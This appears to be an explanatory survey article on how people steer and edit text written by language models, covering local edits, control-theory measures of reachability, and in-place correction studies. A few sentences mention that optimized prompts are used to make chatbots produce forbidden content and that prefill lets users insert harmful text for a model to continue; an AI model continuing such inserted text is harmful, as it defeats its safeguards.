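# Fine-grained human control of text written by language models

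## How people intervene in text a language model writes

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and many people use them to draft emails, reports and essays. When a draft falls short, the user can give a global instruction, which is a request in words that applies to the whole text, such as "make it shorter". The user can also use a local control, which changes a chosen part or a single property of the text without the user having to describe the whole text again. Local controls include retyping a word, marking a sentence for rewriting, picking one of several suggestions and moving a slider for formality.

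According to OpenAI's *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT*, a user can select a sentence in a draft, choose "Ask for changes" and type "Make this sentence warmer". If the user selects nothing and types a request in the chat, ChatGPT revises the whole draft. The user can also type directly in the draft.

### Writing from a prefix

Language models read and write in tokens, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the text already in place, the prefix, the model computes a probability for every token it could write next. A procedure known as decoding picks one of them, the program adds it to the prefix, and the cycle starts again. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text of *n* tokens as a product:

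$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here, $x_i$ is the token the model is writing and $x_{<i}$ is all the tokens before it. Controlled writing adds a condition $C$, the properties the text should have, so each factor becomes $p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, C)$. A user can change the condition, the text already written, or both.

Suppose an office manager asks a model for a short email to a colleague and gets this: "The supplier delivered your team's laptops on Monday. You have left them blocking our corridor ever since. Please collect them by Friday." The laptops came on Wednesday, so the first sentence is false. The second is ruder than the manager would like, and the third is fine. The manager had not told the model the day, so several weekdays were plausible after "laptops on", and decoding happened to pick "Monday". "Monday" then became part of the prefix, and "ever since"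 builds on it. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, describes this kind of writing as committed, because each token conditions all the later ones and the model never goes back to change it.

A chat request for changes usually goes through the same cycle. The old email and the manager's request form the prefix, and the model then writes a new email from the first token to the last. A sentence that nobody wanted to change stays only if the model copies it. Developers do this often enough that OpenAI offers a way to speed it up, which its *Predicted Outputs* recommends for "regenerating a text or code file with minor modifications".

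A diffusion language model instead starts from a full-length draft of blanks and refines every position in parallel over a small number of rounds (*How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, 2026). This makes it better suited than a left-to-right model to filling a gap between two fixed passages. But *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still calls left-to-right writing dominant, and most research on writing with AI uses models that write this way.

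### From the whole text down to the word

In *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization*, Cheng, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022) searched 692 papers, kept the 70 that described people and a model producing text together, and sorted them into five kinds of interaction.

| Interaction | Who starts | What the person does | Does the model respond to the person's changes? |
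|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding model output | Person | Sets preferences or writes a prompt | No |
| Selecting or rating model output | Model | Picks or rates a candidate | No |
| Post-editing | Model | Corrects a finished draft by hand | No |
| Interactive editing | Model | Edits, then edits again | Yes |
| Writing with model assistance | Person | Writes, and takes or ignores suggestions | Yes |

The taxonomy is older than ChatGPT, and two kinds of intervention that are now routine fit it only loosely. It counts a written prompt as guiding, but in a chat the user can keep sending prompts. It has no category for asking for a new version of a selected span (a continuous stretch of text); the closest is interactive editing. The office manager's email shows how the kinds of intervention differ in practice.

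With a global instruction, the manager has to describe both faults in words, for example "the laptops came on Wednesday, and please sound friendlier". The model then writes a new email, probably with the right day, but it may also replace "by Friday" with "whenever suits you". Such a side effect, a change that the user did not ask for, can appear anywhere, so the manager has to reread all three sentences.

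Users can write less when they guide the output by choosing its properties. Cheng and colleagues built a prototype with sliders for length and formality, and a way to highlight the parts of a source text that the summary should keep. A formality slider would soften all three sentences of the email, not just the second, and could not change Monday to Wednesday. Liang and colleagues distinguish content control, or hard control, from attribute control, or soft control. The email needs content control to change the date and attribute control to make it less rude.

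People can choose among candidates without describing what they want. The manager reads three drafts and takes the one that sounds right, which may settle the tone. It may not settle the date, because the model still has no information about the delivery. All three drafts may have "Monday", or each may have a different day. People also seem to take less care when choosing than when writing. One of the 16 people whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed said that picking the best of several summaries was less absorbing than writing one, which would have meant paying attention to every word choice.

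To rewrite a selected span, the manager marks the second sentence and asks for a warmer one. The selection shows where the change goes, so the manager only has to describe the change. How much the manager must check afterwards depends on what keeps the rest of the email in place. If the software cuts out the span and inserts the model's replacement, the first and third sentences stay exactly the same. For program code, *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) contrasts a full rewrite, where the model makes every decision, with sparser edits, where ordinary software preserves whatever the model leaves out. When the model handles the whole document, whether the rest stays the same depends on the model's training. OpenAI's *Introducing canvas* (2024), on an earlier editing window in ChatGPT, reports that the company trained GPT-4o to make targeted edits when a user selected text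 and otherwise to favour rewriting. Even if the other sentences are unchanged, the new one can fit badly with them. For example, if it reads "they have been in our corridor since Monday", the email now has the false date twice.

The model can also propose changes for the person to accept or refuse. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) presents InkSync, an editor in which the model returns each edit as the exact original words and their replacement. The program discards any edit whose original words do not occur in the draft and underlines the others in place. The writer accepts or dismisses each with a click. The manager types nothing and has very little to compare. But the list covers only what the model has flagged, and a model that wrote "Monday" without any information about the delivery is unlikely to flag it. The proposed edits can also introduce errors. Laban and colleagues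 checked 200 documents that people had edited in their first experiment and found minor factual errors in 28% and major ones in 12%. InkSync therefore warns the writer when an edit would add new information. Suggestions can also appear as words ahead of the cursor while a person writes.

Retyping gives the finest control. If the manager changes "Monday" to "Wednesday" and the model does nothing further, this is a small case of post-editing. Only that word changes, so the rude sentence stays, and the manager has to notice that "ever since" now covers a shorter time. The same edit has a different effect when the model continues writing from it. *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for people who prepare training data for models. When the person rests the cursor on a wrong token, the tool lists the 20 tokens that the model rated most probable at that point. The person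 picks one or types something else. The tool keeps everything before the correction, deletes everything after it, and has the model continue from the corrected text. In the paper's example, a person replaces "triangles" with "shapes" from the list, lets the model continue, then types "trapezoid" over a later error that no listed token would have fixed.

In the texts that people approved in this way, the model had written 97.0% of the tokens; people had picked 2.1% from the list and typed 0.9%. So a small amount of human input can determine what a text says, at least when it comes from trained annotators who know what counts as a good answer. In the email, though, the method would discard "Please collect them by Friday", which was right, along with the rude sentence. The manager would have to re-read everything after "Wednesday", but nothing before it. A small edit can therefore change a lot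 of text, and the more text it changes, the more the person has to re-read. The people Cheng and colleagues interviewed expected this, and one worried that after a rewritten first sentence the changes could "really start to ripple".

Continuing from a corrected prefix also requires a kind of access that some companies withhold. Developers call this technique prefill, which Anthropic defines as ending a request with the beginning of the model's own reply, so that the model continues directly from there. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that these two models return an error for such requests. An outside developer can still show them a corrected draft and ask for the rest, but this is again an instruction to the model rather than a direct continuation of its reply.

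### Finding the words and finding the changes

Local controls are meant to ease two difficulties with instructions, the first of which is saying what you want. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, argue that a person writing a prompt may not know what task to set, how to describe it to the model or what to expect back. The request "Write a toast for Taylor" is clear, but it doesn't mention that the toast is for a retirement party, how long it should be or that it should include a joke about golf. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still counts this difficulty among the core challenges for designers, though its evidence that users struggle with prompts and leave out needed detail is a 2023 study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues.

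Tone is harder to specify than facts. In *PersonaMail*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) watched eight people write 24 delicate emails, such as requests for a raise, with four existing tools. Participants could tell that a message felt wrong but had trouble saying why. One-word labels such as "polite" did not express what they meant, and seven of the eight found ready-made tone categories too rigid. They also wanted something between regenerating the whole draft and editing single words. One wished to place frustration, sadness and apology in different parts of the same email, which is hard to ask for in a sentence but fairly easy to do by pointing to those parts. A study of eight people can show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. *DimSteer* (2026) starts from the same observation and tries to let users recognise the style they want instead of describing it. The program shows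 them ways in which the style could vary, and they adjust these.

The other difficulty is seeing what changed, because a chatbot that returns a fully revised draft leaves the author to compare the two versions mentally. When Laban and colleagues surveyed 64 office workers in the United States in 2023, 86% said they carried changes over into their own draft by hand, and 17% said they copied the whole new version. Copying the whole version is risky. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models significantly altered the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct grammar. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) found that the damage adds up over longer work. After 20 successive edits, three of the strongest models of early 2026 had corrupted an average of a quarter of a document's content.

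Software can compare drafts for the author. The editor in *TreeWriter* (2026) shows the original beside the proposed text, highlights the differences and applies nothing until the author confirms. This makes every change visible but does not identify which changes are wrong. In the office email, if both drafts had "Monday", the comparison would not highlight that word.

### What oversight means for a text

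Oversight of a single text means that a person notices a fault, corrects it and takes responsibility for the result. Subramonyam and colleagues use the word in much this sense when they say that people need to provide oversight by validating facts and judging the quality of a model's output. In writing about AI safety, "oversight" often means the supervision of whole AI systems by companies or governments.

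Most of the people Cheng and colleagues interviewed wanted at least to proofread a summary and, as one put it, to "have the final say". Another spoke of being "always responsible for overseeing what the computer does", but also thought most people would accept a finished summary as if it came from an authority. A third felt uneasy about making large changes to what the AI had selected as important. People who accept full responsibility for a text can still miss its faults or hesitate to correct them.

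People who oversee a model's writing may also replace a draft instead of editing it, which takes a lot of work. *Editing with AI* (2025) describes doctors in India who revised a model's draft answers to patients' questions, by editing the text in one condition and by instructing the model in another. When doctors who were editing by hand strongly disagreed with a draft, they commonly deleted it and wrote their own answer.

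A local control can help a user notice problems or correct them. Its worth depends on whether it changes the text as the user asked and nowhere else, whether it improves the text, and whether it saves time once checking is counted as work. The stricter test of the first in control theory is whether a user can reach the wanted text from every starting point. A control can meet one of these criteria and fail another. For example, the manager can correct the date with one click and still send a rude email. People interviewed by Cheng and colleagues disagreed about whether they would save time. One participant expected that correcting a model's draft would save "a lot of time and energy", and another that it would be as much work as writing from scratch. The researchers had written the "AI" summaries themselves, so neither participant had worked with a real model, and it would take experiments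 with working tools to find out which forecast was right.

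## Theory: what it means for a language model to be controllable

Control theory, a branch of engineering mathematics, studies how far someone can steer a system towards a chosen outcome by changing its inputs. Engineers use it for cruise control and aircraft navigation. Since 2023 several research groups have applied it to language models, treating the text so far as the system's state and whatever the user adds as the input. This gives an exact meaning to the loose claim that people can or cannot control a model.

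### Reachable, controllable and calibrated

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso et al., 2026; not the Cheng who studied summarization), a paper and software toolkit from Apple, gives the clearest definitions. It describes a conversation that starts from an opening text $x_0$. At each turn the user sends an input, the model replies, and a program measures the reply as a value $y$, such as its number of words or a formality score. The tester must also choose the set $\mathcal{U}$ of inputs that the user may send, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

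The reachable set from an opening contains every value that the user can obtain after $t$ turns with some sequence of allowed inputs:

$$R_t(x_0) = \{\, y_t(x_0, u) : u \in \mathcal{U}^t \,\}$$

Here $u$ is a sequence of $t$ allowed inputs, and $y_t(x_0, u)$ is the value of the reply that it leads to.

A system is controllable on a set of values if the user can reach every value in the set from every opening. This is a strict requirement, so the paper also defines an α-controllable set, which contains the values that the user can reach from at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the openings.

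The paper's example has four openings: an empty one, "Hi", "Hello" and "Hey". The user may ask for a sentence of any length from 1 to 10. Suppose that lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from exactly three of the four openings, and the other lengths from fewer. The table shows one pattern that fits.

| Opening | Length 2 | Length 3 | Length 5 | Length 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | yes | yes | no |
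| Hi | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Hello | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Hey | no | yes | yes | yes |

With α = 0.25, the controllable set is {2, 3, 5, 8}, or 40% of the available lengths. With α = 0 it is empty, because the model fails to produce each length from at least one opening. For example, it can write a sentence of length 3 after "Hi" but not after "Hello", so someone who had only tried "Hi" would wrongly believe that it could write sentences of that length from any opening.

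These definitions don't require the output to match the request. A model could answer every request for $n$ words, from one to ten, with $11-n$ words. It can reach all ten lengths from every opening, so it is fully controllable, even though a request for ten words produces only one. The model lacks calibration, a close match between the size of the change requested and the size obtained. *GenCtrl* measures calibration by the correlation between requests and results and by the average error, which for this model would be −1 and five words. Someone who can try all ten settings and keep the best result could still use the model, but it would not suit someone with a slider who expects each position to produce the length it indicates.

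The gap also appears in practice. *Persona Dosing* (2026) tests whether activation steering, which changes a model's internal numerical state while it writes, can produce a trait at a chosen strength. The method missed some targets by a wide margin even though they were within its range. At a target of 80, the error was 10.6 points for a trait labelled "evil" and 15.5 points for "hallucinating".

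### How many tries an estimate needs

Because nobody can test every input, the toolkit draws allowed inputs at random, records the results, and treats a value as unreachable if it has not appeared after enough tries. For a continuous measure such as formality, it first divides the scale into $N$ bins and ignores any bin that a random input has less than some small probability $p$ of reaching.

The number of tries follows from a short argument. A bin with probability of at least $p$ escapes a single try with probability at most $1-p$, and escapes $m$ independent tries with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. There are at most $N$ such bins, so the chance of missing one or more of them is at most $N(1-p)^m$. To hold that chance down to δ, the tester needs

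$$m \geq \max\left(N, \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

The formula includes the first term because $m$ tries cannot hit more than $m$ bins. With ten bins and $p$ = δ = 0.05, it gives 104 tries. Using a hundred bins raises that only to 149, so a finer scale adds relatively few tries. Rare outcomes add many more. With ten bins and $p$ = 0.01, the tester needs 528. When Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues checked the formula on one of their models, about 40 tries were enough in a case where the formula gave 104.

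The bound assumes nothing about how the model works, so it can be used on any chatbot. But "unreachable" only means unreachable with the kind of input the tester sampled. If one clever prompt in ten thousand would have produced the wanted value, the method will almost certainly miss it and classify the value as unreachable.

To estimate the controllable set, the toolkit repeats the procedure for $k$ openings and keeps the values that it found from all of them. A second formula gives the number of openings:

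$$k \geq \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

Here ε is the tolerated error from values that the estimate wrongly keeps, and $\delta_C$ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. With α = 0.1 and ε and $\delta_C$ both at 0.05, the tester needs at least 57 openings. The procedure is stricter than the definition because it removes a value if even one opening misses it. In the example with four greetings, it would return an empty set once it had drawn all four. The result can therefore be "not fully controllable" because of a few awkward openings.

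### Asking for a given formality

The main experiment on text used three small open models: SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. The figure in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers it learns in training. After an unrelated conversation opening written by another model, the researchers asked each model for a story with a given percentage of formality. A separate scoring model rated the story's formality between 0 and 1. The next message included the requested score, the actual score and whether the story was too formal or too informal, which is more exact feedback than most real users could give. This continued for up to five turns, and a score within 0.1 of a value counted as reaching it.

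Without examples, none of the three models was fully controllable within five turns, although the range of reachable scores grew, and all three tended to write formal text. The researchers then put five example sentences into the first request, running from 0% formal ("hey man how's it goin") to 100%. With these examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole scale by the fifth turn, while SmolLM3-3B still did not. One request with examples let Qwen and Gemma reach more of the scale than five turns of feedback without them, but the reverse was true for SmolLM3. The researchers had verified that some input could produce the formality values they asked for, including both extremes, so the models could have written the texts even though ordinary requests failed to produce them.

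The feedback did not bring the scores steadily closer to the target either. They often overshot it, most visibly for Qwen and Gemma in the runs with examples. In one dialogue, Qwen3-4B was asked for 25.65% formality. It first wrote a line about being tired of the weather, which scored 12.27%, and after one correction wrote a line about the rain, which scored 25.24%. When asked for 96.31%, it started at 99.72%, and four messages saying that the text was too formal barely changed the score. The model replaced "at once" with "immediately", then with "without delay", and then went back to "at once". This still counted as a success because the result was about three points from the target and the tolerance was ten. The score also doesn't measure meaning, so the model was not penalized for switching from the weather to the rain. Later tests measure such side effects.

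Among Qwen models given no examples, the controllable range kept growing with size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but calibration improved mostly among the smallest models and then levelled off. At 14 billion parameters, the average error was still about 0.25. If requests were random numbers between 0 and 1, random results would give an average error of 0.33, and always writing text that scored 0.5 would give 0.25. Unlike that constant score, the 14-billion model's scores rose with the request. With five examples, the much smaller Qwen3-4B had a median error of 0.09, so showing the model what the numbers meant seems to have mattered more than size on this task.

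Success on one property did not predict success on another. When the researchers asked for sentences with a given average word length, again giving five examples, Gemma3-4B could be controlled over 61% of the range, SmolLM3-3B over 18% and Qwen3-4B over only 7%. Qwen tended to fall back on stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. Yet Qwen was the only one of the three with perfect control over whether a number was odd or even.

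The guarantees hold only for the models, prompts, openings and measures that the researchers tested, as Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues stress. Changing the wording of the request or the formality scorer means running the test again. The models were also much weaker than the chatbots people now write with, so the percentages will date quickly. The distinctions should last longer, because a stronger model can still reach a value but fail to reach it on request.

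### Earlier work on what a prompt can force

The first formal treatment, *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023), grew out of a worry that a hostile user could steer a chatbot into any state. Decoding involves chance, and with enough randomness a model can eventually produce any string of tokens. The paper therefore reserves the word "controllable" for outcomes that a user can bring about almost surely, not just with some probability. It also excludes gibberish and counts all sentences with the same meaning as one outcome. This suits writing rather well, since the office manager with the rude email wants a warmer second sentence and would accept any of a hundred wordings.

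They conclude that a well-trained chatbot is controllable in the space of meanings. The argument is deductive, with few experiments. It assumes that at least one input leads to each sentence a model generates, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

Later the same year, *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) tested a narrower question, whether a short prompt placed before a passage can make a model produce a chosen next token. They used passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of at most ten tokens that worked on Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. The search succeeded at least 97% of the time when the target was the token that came next in the article, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens the model already rated most probable. When the target could be any token in the vocabulary, the rate for Falcon-7b fell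 to 46%, though some of the least probable tokens became the most probable after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

The two experiments allowed different inputs, which may help explain why these figures look so different from the results for three models that could not reliably hit a formality score. Bhargava and colleagues used an optimization program that tries swapping individual tokens, and its prompts need not make sense to a reader. Other researchers have used the same program to find strings that make chatbots produce forbidden content. *GenCtrl* used the kind of request a person might type. A prompt that works can exist even if users are unlikely to find it. The 2023 experiment also controlled only a single token, which is far less text than a paragraph.

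The same paper proves a limit on control. Self-attention is the component of a model through which the representation of one token draws on those of the others. Suppose that the text already in place pulls the output of this component away from the desired one by an amount $\|Y_{x,\perp}\|$ at some position. No prompt of $k$ tokens can then produce the desired output if

$$\|Y_{x,\perp}\| > k\gamma$$

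where γ depends on the existing text, on the component's weights and on a cap on the size of the prompt's token representations. The right-hand side grows with $k$, so a longer prompt can overcome a stronger pull. The theorem covers one layer and not a whole model, but it describes a familiar difficulty: the further the existing text leans in the wrong direction, the more a user has to add in order to outweigh it. Research has since moved beyond prompts. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, survey control by editing a model's parameters and by intervening in its activations as well.

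### What success by hand-editing shows

In the formal model of Bhargava and colleagues, each step offers a choice: the user supplies the next token, or supplies nothing and lets the model write it. Taken literally, this lets the user supply every token and so obtain any text whatever. The authors call this the trivial solution and disregard it. For someone working in a text editor, though, overriding the model is the ordinary way to get a word right. It makes control look perfect, for a reason that has nothing to do with the model:

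1. A person who can delete and retype any word can turn any draft into any text.
2. So if the allowed inputs include retyping, every text is reachable from every draft, and the system is fully controllable.
3. This is true whatever the model is like. It would be true of a model that ignored every request, or one that drew its words at random.
4. A result that comes out the same for an obedient model and a disobedient one is no evidence of obedience.
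5. Therefore, when people obtain the text they want by editing it by hand, their success shows nothing about whether the model does what they ask.

Local control can change how much effort it takes to reach a text. Suppose the user may retype at most $c$ words. With $c = 0$, the reachable set contains only what the model writes by itself or on instruction. With $c$ as large as the number of words in the text, it contains every text. Between these extremes, the reachable set can differ greatly from model to model, so comparing models is informative.

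Researchers in machine translation have measured this effort for years. *An Interactive Machine Translation Framework for Modernizing Historical Documents* (2019) describes the loop that annotators later used on training data. The user corrects the first wrong word and the system rewrites what follows, and this repeats until the user accepts the whole sentence. To test such systems cheaply, researchers simulate the user with a program that corrects towards a fixed reference translation. The simulated user always reaches that translation, so researchers can compare systems only by the effort required. *NMT-Keras* (2018) measures effort as the number of keystrokes and mouse actions divided by the number of characters in the finished sentence. On one English–German test, this was 19.8% for the newer system and 30.5% for the best earlier one.

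*Segment-Based Interactive Machine Translation for Pre-trained Models* (2024) uses several measures, including a simpler one called the word stroke ratio, which is the number of words typed divided by the number of words in the final text. When the office manager changes "Monday" to "Wednesday" in an email of 22 words, the ratio is about 4.5%. The ratio leaves out work other than typing, such as the two minutes the manager may need to find the delivery note before spending ten seconds typing "Wednesday". *MindCopilot* (2026), which models co-writing as a series of suggestions, acceptances and edits, compared several measures of how much the text had changed with the time people spent editing accepted suggestions. Surface measures, which compare the wording before and after, correlated only weakly with this time.

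The model's behaviour after the edit matters too. Once "Wednesday" is in place, one model may continue with a sentence that fits a Wednesday delivery, while another goes back to Monday. Both texts contain the corrected word because a person typed it, so only the words that follow can show whether the model takes account of the correction. A model that contradicts the edit also gives the person another error to fix.

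One can object that the argument relies on a person's ability to retype any word, while real people retype only the words they notice are wrong. A manager who has forgotten the day of the delivery will leave the incorrect "Monday" in the email even though it would be easy to change, so in practice this manager cannot get the correct email.

The objection is sound, and it limits what we can conclude from the first premise, but it does not make hand-editing a test of the model's obedience. If an edited text turns out well, either the person caught the faults or the draft had few. The second possibility would be evidence that the model wrote a good draft, but not that it responds well to control. The objection does change what reachability means for a writer. We need to know which text this person will actually end up with, as well as which texts some sequence of edits would produce.

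Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, build that difference into their mathematics. Let $r$ measure how well a result serves a user's goal. Write $r^*_X$ for the best score that any possible text could get, $r^*_{S_m}$ for the best among the texts that model $m$ can produce, and $r(h(m,r))$ for the score of the text that the person actually obtains. Then

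$$r^*_X - r(h(m,r)) = \underbrace{(r^*_X - r^*_{S_m})}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{(r^*_{S_m} - r(h(m,r)))}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

If we count retyping as part of the system, the producibility gap is zero for every model, because a person with a keyboard can produce any text. All the loss is then in the steerability gap, which includes the faults the person overlooked. Post-editing studies show what these faults tend to be.

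The same paper measured the steerability gap when people can steer a model only with prompts. The researchers had a model rewrite news headlines in a particular style, showed people both versions, and gave them five attempts to prompt the same model to reproduce the rewritten headline. Every target was therefore something the model could write. Across 62 participants, 118 headlines and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raters would have been very satisfied with the results only 17% of the time. The last attempt was closer to the target than the first only about half the time, no better than chance.

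Participants were not allowed to use words that appeared only in the target, because they could otherwise have dictated it. This experiment, too, therefore excludes the trivial solution, and its low score does not mean that a writer working in a text editor would fail. In another respect the task was easier than ordinary writing, because participants could see the goal and compare each result with it. Vafa and colleagues note that real goals are often latent or hard to put into words. Someone who edits with only a half-formed goal has nothing to compare the draft with, and so can miss its faults.

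### Words that typing reaches and sampling does not

Retyping also lets a user add wording that the model may be unable to write at a given point. A model gives nearly every token some probability, including many that would be absurd, so decoding usually excludes the least probable ones. Top-*k* sampling draws only from the *k* most probable tokens. Top-*p* sampling draws only from the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. The excluded tokens can't appear at that point, however many times the user presses "regenerate" with the same preceding text.

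Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured how often truncation removes a word that a human writer chose. They ran five open models over English fiction, Wikipedia articles and news reports, and checked at each position whether truncation would have kept the writer's token.

| Sampling setting | Human-chosen tokens outside the cut |
|---|---|
| Top-*k*, *k* = 10 | 18.1% |
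| Top-*k*, *k* = 20 | 13.0% |
| Top-*k*, *k* = 50 | 8.1% |
| Top-*p*, *p* = 0.9 | 8.0% |
| Top-*p*, *p* = 0.95 | 3.9% |

People usually choose tokens that the model ranks near the top, with a median rank of 1 or 2. Human tokens are lost when many continuations are plausible and the writer picks an unusual one. This happens mainly in content words. In a separate analysis of three versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, keeping only the ten most likely tokens excluded 42.4% of the tokens in content words and 12.0% of those in function words such as "the" and "of". Sampling rules that admit every token above a minimum probability lose fewer human tokens than most of these settings, but the best of them still lost 4 to 5%.

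Small rates per token can add up over a passage. If 8% of tokens fell outside the cut independently of one another, only about one in five human passages of 20 tokens would have every token inside it. This calculation is only illustrative, because exclusions can depend on each other, as Garcés Arias and colleagues point out. A new instruction changes the probabilities, so it can bring an excluded word inside the cut. A user who asks for a particular word by name will probably get it, but naming the word takes as much work as typing it. Some exclusions may not matter, because a token inside the cut may serve just as well. The figures come from older models and from English texts of at most 256 tokens, so they may not hold for current chatbots.

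A local control that offers a menu of the model's most probable tokens leaves out the less probable ones, as top-*k* sampling does. In these tests, a menu with 20 entries would have lacked the writer's token about one time in eight. That is a reason to put a text box next to the menu, as the correction tool for training data does.

The further training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot narrows the choice of next token again. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) estimates the number of plausible next tokens from how widely the model spreads its probability. This training typically cut that number by a factor of two to five, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a text. A user who asks a chatbot for three new drafts may well get three that begin almost alike, and then has to type or describe a different beginning to get one.

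## Technical tests: how a local edit changes what the model writes next

A word that a user types is certain to be in the text. The words that the model writes after it still depend on chance, and the edit influences them only by changing the prefix. Some invented numbers for the office manager's email show the difference. Suppose that after "The supplier delivered your team's laptops on", the model gives "Monday" a probability of 0.4, "Wednesday" 0.1 and the other days 0.5 between them. The email continues "They have been in our corridor", and the model can finish that sentence in three ways:

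| Next words | After "Monday" | After "Wednesday" |
|---|---|---|
| all week | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| since then | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| for two days | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If the manager keeps pressing "regenerate", 10% of drafts will have "Wednesday", and 6% will have "Wednesday" followed by "since then" (0.1 × 0.6). Retyping the day as "Wednesday" raises these figures to 100% and 60%. But "all week", which does not fit a Wednesday delivery, still has a probability of 0.1, so one email in ten will contradict the corrected day. The text before the edit also stays the same, including any subject line that mentions Monday.

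### Correcting an answer in place

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, tested whether continuing from an edited reply works better than describing the error in a new message. As with the correction tool for training data, the model continues from the user's edit, but here the user deletes only the later text that depends on the error. When the user describes the error instead, every earlier version of the reply, including its errors, stays in the model's prefix.

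The main tests evaluated five open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on maths, science, general knowledge, programming and logic puzzles. No people took part. GPT-5-mini simulated the user on all the tasks except the puzzles. It had the correct answer, identified the earliest serious error and suggested a fix without revealing the answer. For in-place correction, it also made the edit.

On two of the tasks, the researchers added a third condition in which the model received the same edited reply, but in a new message, with the whole conversation still in its prefix. The table gives the percentage of questions each model had answered correctly after nine corrections.

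| Task and model | First answer | Error described | Edited reply in a new message | Continued from the edited reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| Maths, Gemma-3-4B | 49.2 | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| Science, Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| Science, Gemma-3-4B | 5.6 | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |

Continuing from the edited reply gave the best result in every row. For Gemma on the science questions, nearly all the gain came from receiving an edited reply instead of a description, and continuing directly raised the score by only two of the 126 questions. For Qwen on maths, all the gain came from continuing directly. The edited replies also contained sentences by GPT-5-mini, a stronger model than the ones it was correcting, which may explain part of their advantage over descriptions.

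The advantage of correcting errors in place over describing them was smaller for larger models. After four corrections on the science questions, Gemma-3-27B reached 58.7% with in-place correction and 51.6% with described errors, while Llama-3.1-70B reached 53.2% and 50.8%. On the logic puzzles, when the feedback covered only two errors at a time, Llama-3.1-70B did slightly worse with in-place correction (47.5% against 49.2%). Current chatbots follow instructions better than any of these models, so they may gain less from in-place correction.

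Editing in place also used fewer tokens, because the conversation did not grow with each correction and the model did not rewrite what came before the edit. At the fourth correction on the science questions, Gemma-3-27B read 783 tokens and wrote 316 with in-place editing. When the errors were described to it instead, it read 3,606 and wrote 679. These counts leave out the work of finding the error and typing the correction.

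A program can check every cell of a logic puzzle solution, so the puzzles show what happens after an edit. When a correction was made in place rather than described, the models fixed more of the wrong cells that the feedback had not mentioned, so the correction did carry over into their later reasoning. But they often overwrote the corrected cells, which is another form of the "all week" problem.

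Choi and colleagues then asked 15 people, who had each written at least one paper in English, to refine Gemma-3-27B's summaries of papers they knew. The participants rated in-place editing above chat feedback on all five questions, with the largest gap on fatigue, and gave the highest ratings to a version with both. They complained that in the chat version the model repeated mistakes and undid changes they had already accepted. In-place editing was less useful when they did not know how to fix a passage themselves. Choi and colleagues did not measure how long the work took or how accurate the summaries were.

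In-place correction needs prefill, the option to supply the start of the model's reply. In 2025, Arnold and Kim's *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* described prefill as part of many commercial services. Most commercial providers now do not offer it, according to Choi and colleagues, so developers who want it mostly have to run open models themselves. Prefill is also risky because a user can insert harmful text and have the model continue from it. Without prefill, a developer can still put the edited reply in a new message, which in the tests above achieved between none and nearly all of the gain from in-place correction.

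### Choosing each next word of a revision

Arnold and Kim use the same technique one word at a time. The user asks for a revision as usual, then writes the model's answer by typing words or tapping buttons that show likely next words, as on a phone keyboard. The program adds each word to the prefix and computes new suggestions from there.

In their invented example, a Wikipedia editor called Alex wants a more engaging introduction to an article on the book *Six Thinking Hats*. Alex types "The book" and accepts the title and the author's name from the suggestion buttons. The next three suggestions are "revolutionized", "presents" and "is", and Alex picks "presents". The next three are "a revolutionary", "an innovative" and "a groundbreaking". All three are exaggerations, so Alex stops to read the rest of the article and types "a structured" instead. Most of the next phrase, "approach to thinking,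 both individually and collectively", then comes from the suggestions. A chatbot might well have written "a groundbreaking" within a finished paragraph, where it is easier to overlook.

Arnold and Kim propose describing such tools by an amplification ratio, which is the entropy (amount of information) of what the system produces divided by the entropy of what the user puts in. A short request for a whole essay has a high ratio. Tapping one of three buttons supplies at most about 1.6 bits, but the user does it every word or two, so the ratio is much lower. Even when the ratio is low, a user can tap quickly through whatever comes up without thinking about it.

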